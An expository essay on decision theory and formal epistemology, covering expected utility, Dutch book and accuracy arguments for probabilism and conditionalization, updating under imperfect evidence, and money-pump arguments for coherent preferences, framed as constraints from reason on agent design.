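# How norms of rationality constrain the design of agents, and the case for updateless decision procedures

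## What it means for reason to constrain an agent

Norms of rationality are standards for how an agent should form beliefs, revise them and choose what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. The word often also covers animals, firms and machines that behave as if they had preferences about the world. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty in philosophy, economics and statistics, mostly uses norms of rationality to assess choices. These norms may also help explain what agents are like. If sound reasoning allows only some ways of believing and choosing, perhaps a capable agent can take only some forms.

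Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, ask why some possible forms of agent exist and others do not. They place known systems in three spaces: one for living things without neurons, one for nervous systems and artificial agents, and one for pairings of people with AI systems. The known systems form clusters with large gaps between them. *Cognition spaces* attributes the gaps to evolutionary contingency, physical constraints and the limitations of design, and does not include norms of rationality among its explanations. It also warns, about the space of systems without neurons, that an empty region is not necessarily an impossible one. A large part of the human–AI space, where complex cognition is combined with rich exchange in language, was mostly empty until large language models arrived.

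Another classification gives reason a place of its own, next to two more familiar sources of limits:

- Constraints from being a persisting thing. An agent has to keep itself distinct from its surroundings while still taking in resources and information from them. Whatever cannot manage both does not last long enough to act.
- Constraints from natural selection. Where individuals vary, pass on their traits, and survive and reproduce at different rates because of those traits, some designs spread and others vanish. Each generation also starts from what the last one left, so history closes some paths and opens others.
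- Constraints from reason. These concern which acts, which belief updates and which general algorithms a reasonable normative account of rational behaviour allows.

On Earth, the three kinds of constraint took effect in that order, because something had to persist before selection could work on it, and selection had to produce fairly sophisticated minds before norms of reasoning could apply. An engineer who builds an agent from scratch need not repeat the sequence. The first two kinds depend on the environment, which affects what a body can withstand and which traits spread. Constraints from reason rest on truths such as those of arithmetic and probability, which hold in any environment. Because constraints from reason extend to general algorithms, they can apply to an agent's whole way of deciding as well as to single acts. This matters for updateless procedures, which choose a complete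 plan in advance and then carry it out.

### Normative, descriptive and selection claims

"Agents maximize expected utility" can mean at least three things. It can be a normative claim that agents ought to choose the option whose possible results are best on average, weighted by probability. It can also be a descriptive claim about how agents do choose, or a claim about selection, concerning which agents persist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes a similar range of readings within expected utility theory. An agent may be trying to maximize its welfare, may behave as if it were trying to, without deliberating, or may only be contributing unthinkingly to the fitness of its population.

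Evidence on one of these claims does not carry over to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* acknowledges that expected utility theory makes false predictions in many real situations, but this does not settle whether people should follow the theory. Similarly, Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers by succession and induction, are the standard for correct addition, but they do not describe how a child adds, and nobody would use them to teach a child. The encyclopedia's entry on bounded rationality therefore distinguishes prescriptive theories from normative ones. A prescriptive theory starts with a fixed standard and gives advice that takes into account what a particular organism or machine can do.

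The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* shows that behaviour can fit an optimizing description without any reasoning behind it. When an experimenter confines the mould to a network of channels between food sources, it settles on short, well-connected routes. Solé and colleagues model this as minimizing a transport cost, but stress that the organism does not compute the minimum in any representational sense. The routes result from the mould's growth and the network the experimenter imposed.

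*Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021) proposes a research programme that studies agents through results about what they are like if they survive a given kind of selection or optimization. In a review posted beneath the proposal, DragonGod explains that such a theorem leaves out the details of the selection process and keeps only the measure of performance. An agent could satisfy such a theorem without ever considering a norm.

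The claim that reason constrains agents links what a norm of rationality requires to what agents actually do. A norm alone does not prevent agents who violate it from existing, since people violate norms of rationality every day. The claim therefore also requires that agents of some kind, presumably those able to work out what the norm requires, come to satisfy it, and that they do so partly because the norm is sound.

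### An agent with an umbrella

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Each morning a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella. The walker's credence in rain, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.4. This credence is also the walker's prior, because the walker holds it before observing anything. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 whether or not it rains. Going without it is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

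Those last numbers are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the walker's own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory says they are usually fixed by offering gambles between the best and the worst outcome. A utility of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 means that the walker finds a day with the umbrella exactly as good as a 60% chance of a dry, unencumbered walk and a 40% chance of a soaking. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative spacing of the utilities reflects the walker's preferences and can change the decision. In the entry's umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 10 for walking dry and free, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the outcomes rank in the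 same order, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

Decision theorists disagree about what "given A" means, but the disagreement makes no difference here, because the act neither influences the weather nor is evidence about it. For our walker, carrying has an expected utility of 6, and leaving has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. On the prior alone, the walker has no reason to favour either.

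The walker now also sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike. The probability of a rain forecast is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The probability of a rain forecast followed by rain is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so after a rain forecast the walker's credence in rain should rise to 0.32/0.44, about 0.73. After a dry forecast it should fall to 0.08/0.56, about 0.14. Updating in this way is called conditionalization. On learning something, the walker adopts the credences previously held conditional on it.

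A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. With two forecasts and two acts there are four.

| Policy | If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is dry | Value before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | carry | leave | 7.44 |
| Always carry | carry | carry | 6 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | 6 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | leave | carry | 4.56 |

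The value of following the forecast, 7.44, is the sum of two parts. A rain forecast has probability 0.44 and leads to carrying, which contributes 0.44 × 6 = 2.64. A dry forecast that proves right has probability 0.48 and contributes 0.48 × 10 = 4.8, while one that proves wrong contributes nothing. A policy may also randomize, for example by having the walker toss a coin after some forecasts. Its value is then a weighted average of the four values in the table, so it cannot exceed 7.44.

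The table gives each policy's ex ante value, which is its value before the agent sees the forecast. Ex post values are calculated after the agent sees it. If the forecast is rain, carrying is worth 6 and leaving is worth about 2.73. If the forecast is dry, carrying is still worth 6, but leaving is worth about 8.57.

What the agent can observe limits the policies it can follow. Solé and colleagues define a policy as a probability distribution over actions given the state of the system and of its environment. If the walker could respond to the weather itself, the best policy would be worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4. But the walker sees only a forecast, and no policy that depends on the forecast alone is worth that much.

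A decision procedure is a rule that takes the agent's situation, as the agent sees it, and returns an act. Different procedures can produce the same policy. One walker hears the forecast, conditionalizes on it, and works out which act is now better. Another compares the four policies the night before and in the morning follows the one that came out best. A third learned in childhood to do as the radio suggests and has never calculated anything. All three follow the forecast, so someone watching them leave the house would see no difference in policy.

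Dynamic consistency is the property of still preferring, at each later point, to carry out the plan that one judged best at the start. The first walker has it. Following the forecast is the best plan ex ante, and whichever forecast arrives, the act it prescribes is also the better one ex post. This is no accident of the numbers, because the ex ante value of a policy is the average of its ex post values, weighted by the probability of each forecast:

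0.44 × 6 + 0.56 × 8.57 ≈ 7.44

Picking the best act after each forecast therefore also gives the best total, provided that the walker updates credences by conditionalization, the utilities stay fixed, and the forecast and the weather are independent of the policy. The argument would fail, for example, if the forecaster looked up the walker's plans before deciding what to announce.

Without those conditions, the walker can abandon a plan in the morning. Suppose the walker plans to follow the forecast but, on hearing a dry one, distrusts it and ends up with a credence in rain of 0.5. Leaving the umbrella then looks worth only 5, so the walker carries it. Since this happens after every dry forecast, the walker always carries the umbrella, a policy worth 6 ex ante, compared with 7.44 for the plan. A change in tastes can also make the walker abandon the plan. If the umbrella seems such a nuisance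 at the door that the utility of carrying it drops to 2, the walker will leave it at home even after a rain forecast, because leaving it is worth 2.73.

The normative, descriptive and selection claims also differ in this example. Under expected utility theory, the walker should follow the forecast, given the original credences and utilities. Finding out whether people in a rainy town do follow it requires observing them. If a soaking were fatal, selection would favour walkers who always carry an umbrella, because those who follow the forecast get wet with probability 0.08 a day and only about 8% of them would be alive after thirty days (0.92^30). The normative and selection claims can differ because utility measures an agent's preferences, which need not track its survival.

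### What a constraint from reason would have to do

A norm constrains the design of agents only if it rules out some designs. A walker who does the opposite of what the forecast suggests seems irrational, but the behavior may fit decision theory if the walker enjoys defying forecasters and that pleasure counts as part of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory raises the worry that any violation of the theory can be explained away by redescribing outcomes in this way. In its usual, minimal form, the theory also requires only that an agent's beliefs and desires fit together, not that the beliefs be reasonable or the desires appropriate. Such a norm can exclude a design only if there is some limit on how finely outcomes may be described.

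One reasonable account of rationality may also permit a design that another forbids. Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on its rivals, lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that cannot be ranked against each other, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Theories that allow for risk aversion can permit a cautious walker to carry the umbrella every day to avoid the 8% chance of a soaking, even with the utilities given above.

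The norm must also exclude the design for a reason that holds across environments. Single policies are poor candidates for this because the best policy changes with the environment. If the forecast were right only 20% of the time, doing the opposite would be worth 7.44 and following it 4.56. If carrying were worth 9, the best policy would be to carry always, at 9 against 8.76 for following the forecast. An agent's decision procedure, the way it gets from its prior, utilities and evidence to an act, could stay fixed through such changes.

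A result about sorting, which DragonGod offers as an analogy for selection theorems, shows what a constraint from reason would look like. Any algorithm that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs at least a certain number of comparisons in the worst case. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways. Each comparison has two possible answers, so six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 orders, and any such algorithm will sometimes need seven. This limit is mathematical, so it applies to every machine and programmer. Similarly, if reason constrains belief and choice, some ways of revising credences or choosing acts would have to fail whatever the state of the world, the agent's evidence or its preferences.

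## What coherence requires of beliefs and their revision

The main arguments about credences are meant to show that certain credences, or certain ways of changing them, do badly however the world turns out. *Probabilism*, the norm for credences at a single moment, requires them to follow the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a proposition that is certain to be true has credence 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Credences in rain and in no rain must therefore add up to 1.

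### Beliefs at a single moment

An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If she buys both for $1.20, exactly one pays, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, she would sell the pair for 80 cents and then owe the buyer $1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that every violation of the probability axioms exposes an agent to one. Later theorems established the converse, that no finite Dutch book can be made against an agent who follows the axioms.

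The argument applies even if the agent never meets a bookmaker. The two tickets together are as good as a dollar, but she values them at $1.20. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, treats the loss as a sign of a fault in belief. His premise is that an ideally rational agent who cares only about her net worth would not knowingly and avoidably make deals that are sure to reduce it. If her goals are coherent and each deal maximizes expected utility, the fault must lie in her credences. A critic can still question the link between credences and prices, because the argument assumes that small sums of money have a steady value for the agent and that she would accept both bets together if she would accept each alone. An agent who sees the loss coming may refuse the second ticket and save 20 cents, but her credences still imply a price of $1.20 for a sure dollar.

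Richard Cox, a physicist, derived the rules of probability in 1946 without any mention of betting. E. T. Jaynes, another physicist, later made the derivation the foundation of a textbook, in which he imagined designing a robot that reasons from incomplete information. They started from desiderata. Degrees of plausibility should be real numbers, they should move with the evidence in the direction common sense expects, and two valid ways of working out the same plausibility should give the same answer. Suppose that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, through some function F. For three propositions, one can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two first. Consistency then requires

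F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is continuous and increases in both arguments, it must be multiplication on a suitably rescaled measure of plausibility. This gives the product rule, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A) is the credence in B conditional on A. If the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, a similar step gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1.

Some rival calculi drop the assumption that one number can summarize an agent's uncertainty about a proposition. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) generalizes probability by letting an agent put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among the members. Someone who knows only that the answer is the father or the mother can put all the weight on the pair. They then have belief 0 in both "father" and "not father", whereas someone who knows that it was the mother has belief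 0 in "father" and 1 in "not father". Cox's and Jaynes's arguments therefore constrain only designs that summarize uncertainty in one number. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a different gap in 1999. He built a finite set of propositions with a measure that meets Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into a probability, so the proof works only if the set of propositions is also rich enough.

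The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce introduced in 1998, starts from the aim of having credences close to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so they are more accurate in either case, and the agent can work this out without checking the weather. Joyce showed that, for a family of such measures, whenever a set of credences breaks the probability axioms, some other set is more accurate however the world turns out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* traces the argument to a dominance principle, on which credences are irrational if some alternative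 has greater epistemic utility in every possible case.

The argument depends heavily on how inaccuracy is measured. If inaccuracy were plain distance instead of squared distance, both pairs would score 1.0 whether or not it rained, and no pair would ever beat another in both cases. Pettigrew lists three properties that accuracy arguments require of a measure: additivity, continuity and strict propriety. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with probabilistic credences expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. Plain distance is not strictly proper, because by that measure a person with credence 0.6 in rain would expect a credence of 1 to be more accurate. Relying on propriety is somewhat circular, since it treats every probabilistic state as one that a reasonable agent could stand by. The argument also assumes that accuracy is what matters about beliefs, but Lewis, Fallis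 and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, cast doubt on the view that accuracy is the only epistemic value.

These derivations have different weak points, so together they support probabilism more than any one of them does alone. Someone who distrusts the betting argument can still accept the accuracy argument, and someone who distrusts scoring rules can accept Cox's theorem. But all of them allow an agent to be 99% confident of rain under a clear sky, as long as she is 1% confident that it won't rain.

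### Three arguments for conditionalization

The probability axioms don't limit how credences change. An agent could satisfy them every day and still hold unrelated opinions from one day to the next. Conditionalization would prevent that. David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for it, which Paul Teller published in 1973.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in E and credence 0.6 in H conditional on E, but plans to have credence 0.4 in H if she learns E. A bookmaker who knows the plan offers her three deals, each fair by her credences at the time.

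| Deal | If E is true | If E is false |
|---|---|---|
| She buys for $0.60 a bet that pays $1 if H is true and refunds her if E is false | −$0.60, and she holds the bet | $0 |
| She sells the bet back for $0.40 once she has learned E | +$0.40, and the bet is gone | $0 |
| She pays $0.10 at the start for a ticket worth $0.20 if E is true | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

She loses 10 cents either way. If she had planned a credence above 0.6, the bookmaker would have reversed the two deals on H and still sold her a ticket on E. An agent who conditionalizes is safe from this kind of book, because she would buy and sell the bet at the same price. An agent with no plan may also escape, since the bookmaker must know in advance which way her credence will move. The argument therefore applies to agents that follow a fixed rule, as a designed agent normally does.

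A second argument for conditionalizing appeals to accuracy. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy of any updating rule, given certain conditions. Their reasoning considers each possible piece of evidence separately. Conditional on E, the agent's prior gives H a probability of 0.6. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.6 in H then has an expected inaccuracy of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while the planned credence of 0.4 has 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.28. Since E has probability 0.5, the plan raises her overall expected inaccuracy by 0.02. The same comparison works for every possible piece of evidence, so the best complete rule is to conditionalize on whichever one she learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that the main assumption is again strict propriety,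 which ensures that P(H|E) is the credence in H with the lowest expected inaccuracy according to P(·|E).

This argument uses the agent's prior to calculate the expectation. R. A. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018), avoided this by scoring the prior and the plan together. They showed that if the agent plans to do anything other than conditionalize on the prior, some other pair of prior and plan has a better total score in every possible world. In the running example, the agent's prior is 0.3 for "E and H", 0.2 for "E without H" and 0.5 for "not E". Conditionalizing on a rival prior of 0.235, 0.265 and 0.5 gives a credence of 0.47 in H after E. The totals below add the Brier scores of the prior and the planned posterior over the three possibilities.

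| What is true | Her prior and plan | The rival pair |
|---|---|---|
| E and H | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| E without H | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| Not E | 0.380 | 0.375 |

The rival is slightly more accurate in each row. It also has a different prior, so the argument counts against her combination of plan and prior but doesn't settle which she should change. A counterexample later refuted one claim of the published theorem, and *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* bases its statement of the result on both the original and later work.

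The standard Dutch book and dominance arguments for conditionalization also assume that whatever an agent becomes certain of is true, which most people would reject. Michael Rescorla pointed this out and gave a Dutch book argument that doesn't need the assumption. Pettigrew (2020) generalized Rescorla's argument and extended the dominance argument in the same way, so becoming certain of something false does not by itself exempt an agent from conditionalizing.

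### Whether the plan binds the agent later

In all three arguments, the standard is the agent's position before the evidence arrives. Lewis's bookmaker exploits a gap between the agent's present conditional credence and the credence she plans to adopt. Greaves and Wallace calculate expectations using her prior. Briggs and Pettigrew score a prior and a plan together, and *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* stresses that the agent has both at the same time.

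Once she has learned E and moved to 0.4, her new credence gives 0.4 an expected inaccuracy of 0.24 and 0.6 an expected inaccuracy of 0.28. Strict propriety, which was a reason against the plan beforehand, is now a reason for her to keep the 0.4 it produced. She is also willing to sell the bet at 40 cents, because she thinks that is what it is worth. Criticizing her at this point requires a further norm that connects the two times, such as a requirement to carry out one's plans.

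Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, doubts that conditionalizing is even a good plan. Someone who judges a plan by its results should consider the situations in which she carries it out. In those situations E is true, but she has also learned E, which can itself be informative if her source reports selectively, and she has adopted the planned credence. In Horowitz's example, a friend who likes to make your beliefs come true is choosing between a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. You learn that she is getting a salamander. If you are then certain that it is red, she will pick the red one, and if you are evenly divided, she will toss a coin. A plan to become certain is perfectly accurate, while conditionalizing leaves you with credence 0.5 in each salamander. The example violates Greaves and Wallace's condition that the facts in question do not depend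 on which rule the agent adopts. Horowitz concludes that conditionalizing is a good *disposition*, which others can assess from outside by asking whether the agent's response fits what she has learned.

Some philosophers deny that earlier beliefs directly constrain later ones. Brian Hedden, for example, holds that rationality depends on an agent's present perspective. On this view, credences she has forgotten cannot bind her, and those she remembers should count for no more than the opinions of an equally well-informed stranger. Schwarz answers that the norm governs the process by which one state turns into the next, and does not require the agent to look up her old credences and adopt a revised copy. If someone watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out, she should believe that one is left, and explaining why requires relating her present state to the earlier one.

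Schwarz's reading is more useful for designing agents. He suggests that we naturally treat epistemic norms as partial construction manuals for ideal agents, which cover what the agent would do after any evidence and not just what it happens to do. An engineer has to choose the updating process before the evidence comes in, and the arguments do constrain that choice, given their assumptions. They have much less force for an agent who already has the evidence and is deciding afresh what to believe.

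One derivation of conditionalization uses neither plans nor scores. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) reports Bas van Fraassen's result that two conditions suffice. After learning B, the agent must give B probability 1, and the update must not depend on how she represents the possibilities. This still assumes that the new credences are a function of the old ones and the evidence, which Hedden would deny. Similar conditions are too weak for an agent who represents uncertainty by a set of probability functions. They allow a rule that, after she learns B and then C, keeps every function that gives C probability 1, regardless of what probability it gives B.

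### Agents whose evidence deteriorates

The view that beliefs should fit one's current evidence seems close to conditionalization. The two agree in ordinary life but differ when evidence deteriorates. Suppose that someone builds a perfect duplicate of you and your kitchen. On a widely held view of evidence, your evidence no longer favours your being the original, and your credence that you once went to school should drop to about one half. Schwarz argues that you should keep the earlier belief. If you don't, a bookmaker can sell you a bet on Monday for $0.90 that pays $1 if you went to school, then buy it back on Saturday for $0.60, leaving you with a sure loss of 30 cents. Your credence has also moved foreseeably away from the truth. For credences about one's own location, which this case involves, Schwarz's *Dynamic rationality* replaces conditionalization with an amended rule that keeps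 its accuracy and Dutch book guarantees.

Schwarz has a second case against the reply that real memories are evidence and the duplicate has only apparent ones. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and your credence is 1/3 for each. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, the experimenter erases the memory that night and puts you into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. On the view that only real memories are evidence, your credence in blue by Wednesday should be close to 1 if the treasure is in the blue chest and 1/2 if it is not. Your credence therefore rises from 1/3 whatever happens, to an average of about 2/3. Conditional credences cannot all be higher than the prior, because they average out to it.

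Ideally you would remember what you saw, but no design can do so reliably when the erasure leaves no trace of it in your Wednesday state. Schwarz therefore prefers that you stay at 1/3 for each chest, as if you had learned nothing. He also accepts that forgetting can be rational for creatures with limited storage. None of this weakens the case for coherent revision. He argues against the idea that an agent could rebuild its beliefs from present evidence alone, and adds that the best attainable update depends on what the agent's memory can preserve.

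### Agents with imperfect sensitivity

Conditionalization also assumes that the agent responds perfectly to some propositions, updating on such a proposition E if and only if E is true. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, describes a related assumption, that whenever e is someone's total evidence, e entails that e is their total evidence. Real sensors and minds are less dependable, so Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, compare rules by what happens when a fallible agent *plans* to follow them. The most accurate rule is to be certain of every truth, but a fallible agent who plans to follow it will often end up certain of falsehoods.

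One of their cases is a clock with twelve positions and no markings. You will guess the pointer's position, and you are equally likely to be right, one step too low or one step too high. If you guess 3, the pointer is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4, so you should spread your credence evenly over those positions. This matches the plan of conditionalizing on the pointer's being within one step of its actual position, even though you will often apply the plan to the wrong position. The match depends on the three outcomes being equally likely. If you were right half the time and off by one a quarter of the time in each direction, the best credences after a guess of 3 would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which conditionalizing on that range would not produce.

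In another case, you are waiting for an old friend, and the next person through the door is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognize the friend, but you mistake a stranger for the friend half the time. It seems natural to say that your evidence settles the matter when the friend comes in but leaves both possibilities open when a stranger does. The table gives the expected Brier score (lower is better) for three plans.

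| Plan for the credence that it is the friend | If it is the friend | If it is a stranger | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on that evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.313 |
| Ignore what you see | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
| Isaacs and Russell's best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 |

Planning to conditionalize does worse than not updating, because a quarter of the time you end up certain that a stranger is your friend. The best plan is to have credence 2/3 that it is your friend when you feel recognition, because the friend accounts for two thirds of the times you feel it. This plan does not make you certain of anything when the friend arrives, so it is not conditionalization on any proposition about who came in.

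According to Isaacs and Russell, the classical picture is correct in their simpler models when the agent is perfectly sensitive to which of several alternatives is true and perfectly insensitive to everything else. Otherwise, they describe updating as "a question of robot design", in which one builds the best believing machine from the parts available. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, objects that their space of plans is too restrictive and that they treat different defects alike. Having an imprecise thermometer is not a failing in the sense that having the wrong credence is. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.8, a person who can only have credences of 0, 0.5 or 1 may do best with one of them, but all three are wrong.

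These cases are a serious problem for the simple instruction to conditionalize on one's evidence, but much less of a problem for probabilistic design. The designer still finds the right response by applying Bayes's theorem to the machine's own errors, since 2/3 is the conditional probability of "friend" given the feeling of recognition.

### How many updates count as conditionalization

Perhaps almost any change of belief can be treated as conditioning if the set of possibilities is large enough. If someone believes a die is fair and learns that it landed on an odd number, she can condition on that event. If she learns instead that the die is biased, with an expected score of 5, no set of the six outcomes expresses what she has learned. *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space* (2025) discusses Brian Skyrms's proposal to extend the set of possibilities until it includes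 the new information as an event. Conditioning on that event gives results consistent with the maximum entropy rule, which picks the most evenly spread probabilities that fit the information.

*Superconditioning* is the general form of this move. One adds propositions to the agent's prior without changing the original credences, then obtains the new credences by conditioning on something in the larger space. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell showed in 1982 that, with finitely many possibilities, this works whenever the change doesn't raise any credence from 0. We can therefore represent the agent who was vulnerable to Lewis's Dutch book as updating by conditioning. Her credence in H given E should be 0.6, but she moves to 0.4. If we add a proposition F that, given E, has probability 0.4 if H is true and 0.9 if it is false, conditioning on both E and F gives her a credence in H of 0.24/(0.24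 + 0.36) = 0.4.

Longer histories can have such a reconstruction too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) considers an agent who repeatedly discovers possibilities she had not thought of. If each step satisfies the paper's extended version of Bayesian updating, her whole sequence of beliefs can be reconstructed from a single prior over a larger space.

So, given superconditioning, one observed change of credence is hardly ever proof of irrationality. A complete plan, whose possible outcomes are all known, is much harder to excuse. Our agent intends to move to 0.4 *every* time she learns E, so F would have to be true every time, but the reconstruction gives F a probability of only 0.6 given E. No other added proposition would help, because no weighted average of her possible later credences equals her prior. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites a result by Shmaya and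 Yariv that beliefs are consistent with Bayes's rule whenever the prior lies strictly within the range that weighted averages of the posteriors cover.

Noor and Yang also restate a theorem connecting conditionalization with dynamic consistency, which they present as a standard result that Ghirardato first formalized in 2002. Suppose that an agent maximizes expected utility, with the same utilities before and after receiving a signal. She is dynamically consistent if, whenever she initially prefers option f to g in the event that signal s arrives, she still prefers f once it does. According to the theorem, she is dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes's rule on some *subjective experiment*, meaning her own view of how likely each signal is in each state of the world. Her initial ranking of what to do after s depends only on her initial credences conditional on s. If her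 later ranking is the same, her later credences must equal those conditional credences, because an expected-utility ranking determines the probabilities behind it.

Because credences are subjective, an agent can update correctly and still look mistaken to an observer. In the earlier example, the walker has credence 0.4 in rain and the forecast is right 80% of the time, so an observer expects the walker's credence to be 0.73 after a rain forecast. But the walker may think there is only a 50% chance that the forecaster works as advertised, and that otherwise the forecasts are coin tosses. The walker should then expect the forecast to be right 65% of the time, and the correct credence after a rain forecast is 0.55. To the observer, the walker seems to underreact to the evidence, even though the walker has conditionalized perfectly.

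Noor and Yang's own theorems limit this excuse. Under complete trust, only the ratios between a signal's probabilities matter. A severe warning with probability 0.08 before rain and 0.02 before a dry day should change the walker's beliefs exactly as much as one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A distrustful walker reacts less to the rare warning, since its rarity suggests that something is wrong with the source. Noor and Yang show that an agent who violates only this ratio condition, and satisfies their other axioms for Bayesian updating, still updates by Bayes's rule, but on a mixture of the stated experiment and an alternative of her own. Several prominent non-Bayesian rules satisfy the ratio condition and break one of the other axioms, so an observer who sees an agent respond to many different sources can tell distrust from faulty updating. In an experiment by Hu (2026), which Noor and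 Yang cite, 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the source.

The freedom also belongs only to the observer. An outsider who sees only the walker's final credences can attribute many different views of the forecaster to the walker. But the walker already has a particular view, which together with the prior allows only one credence in rain after each forecast.

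## What coherence requires of preferences and plans

Dutch books expose faults in an agent's credences. The arguments that preferences must fit expected utility theory also describe agents who lose money through steps they willingly take, but these arguments need stronger assumptions than Dutch book arguments do. They concern four axioms that go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The axioms apply to lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result.

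- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and the same Z otherwise, whenever p is above 0.
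- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her preferences, so that she finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. An agent who violates independence has no such representation, but the theorem does not show that she will be harmed as a result. A further argument is needed to show that agents should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave her worse off than she began.

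### Paying to go in circles

The money pump first appeared in 1955, in work by Donald Davidson and his co-authors (Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates it with a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

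Suppose that she starts with one lump and would pay more than $1 to satisfy each of these preferences. She pays $1 to swap one lump for three, $1 to swap three for two, and $1 to swap two for one. She now has the coffee she started with and is $3 poorer.

She can escape this version by looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that after accepting the second she would also accept the third, and end up with one lump and a $3 loss. She therefore pays $1 for the cup with three lumps, which she prefers to her original cup, and refuses the second offer. Gustafsson's improved pump exploits this foresight by requiring payment first.

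| Offer, in order | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 to end the trading | one lump, $1 poorer | two lumps | accept |
| Swap one lump for two, free | two lumps | three lumps | would accept |
| Swap one lump for three, free | three lumps | one lump | would accept |

She works upwards from the last row and finds that refusing the first offer would lead to two lumps. She prefers one lump to two by more than a dollar, so she pays, although refusing all three offers would have left her with one lump for free. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of the same kind can cost her over $1 million, provided small changes in her wealth do not affect her preferences.

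The argument needs the usual limit on how finely the agent may describe outcomes. Otherwise, she could refuse to pay because she prefers two lumps to "one lump, bought when I could have had it free". Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This removes her reason for refusing, but it requires a judgement about what a rational agent may care about, which the four axioms do not supply.

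It also needs a principle he calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on offers she has already turned down. Most disputes about completeness and independence are ultimately about it.

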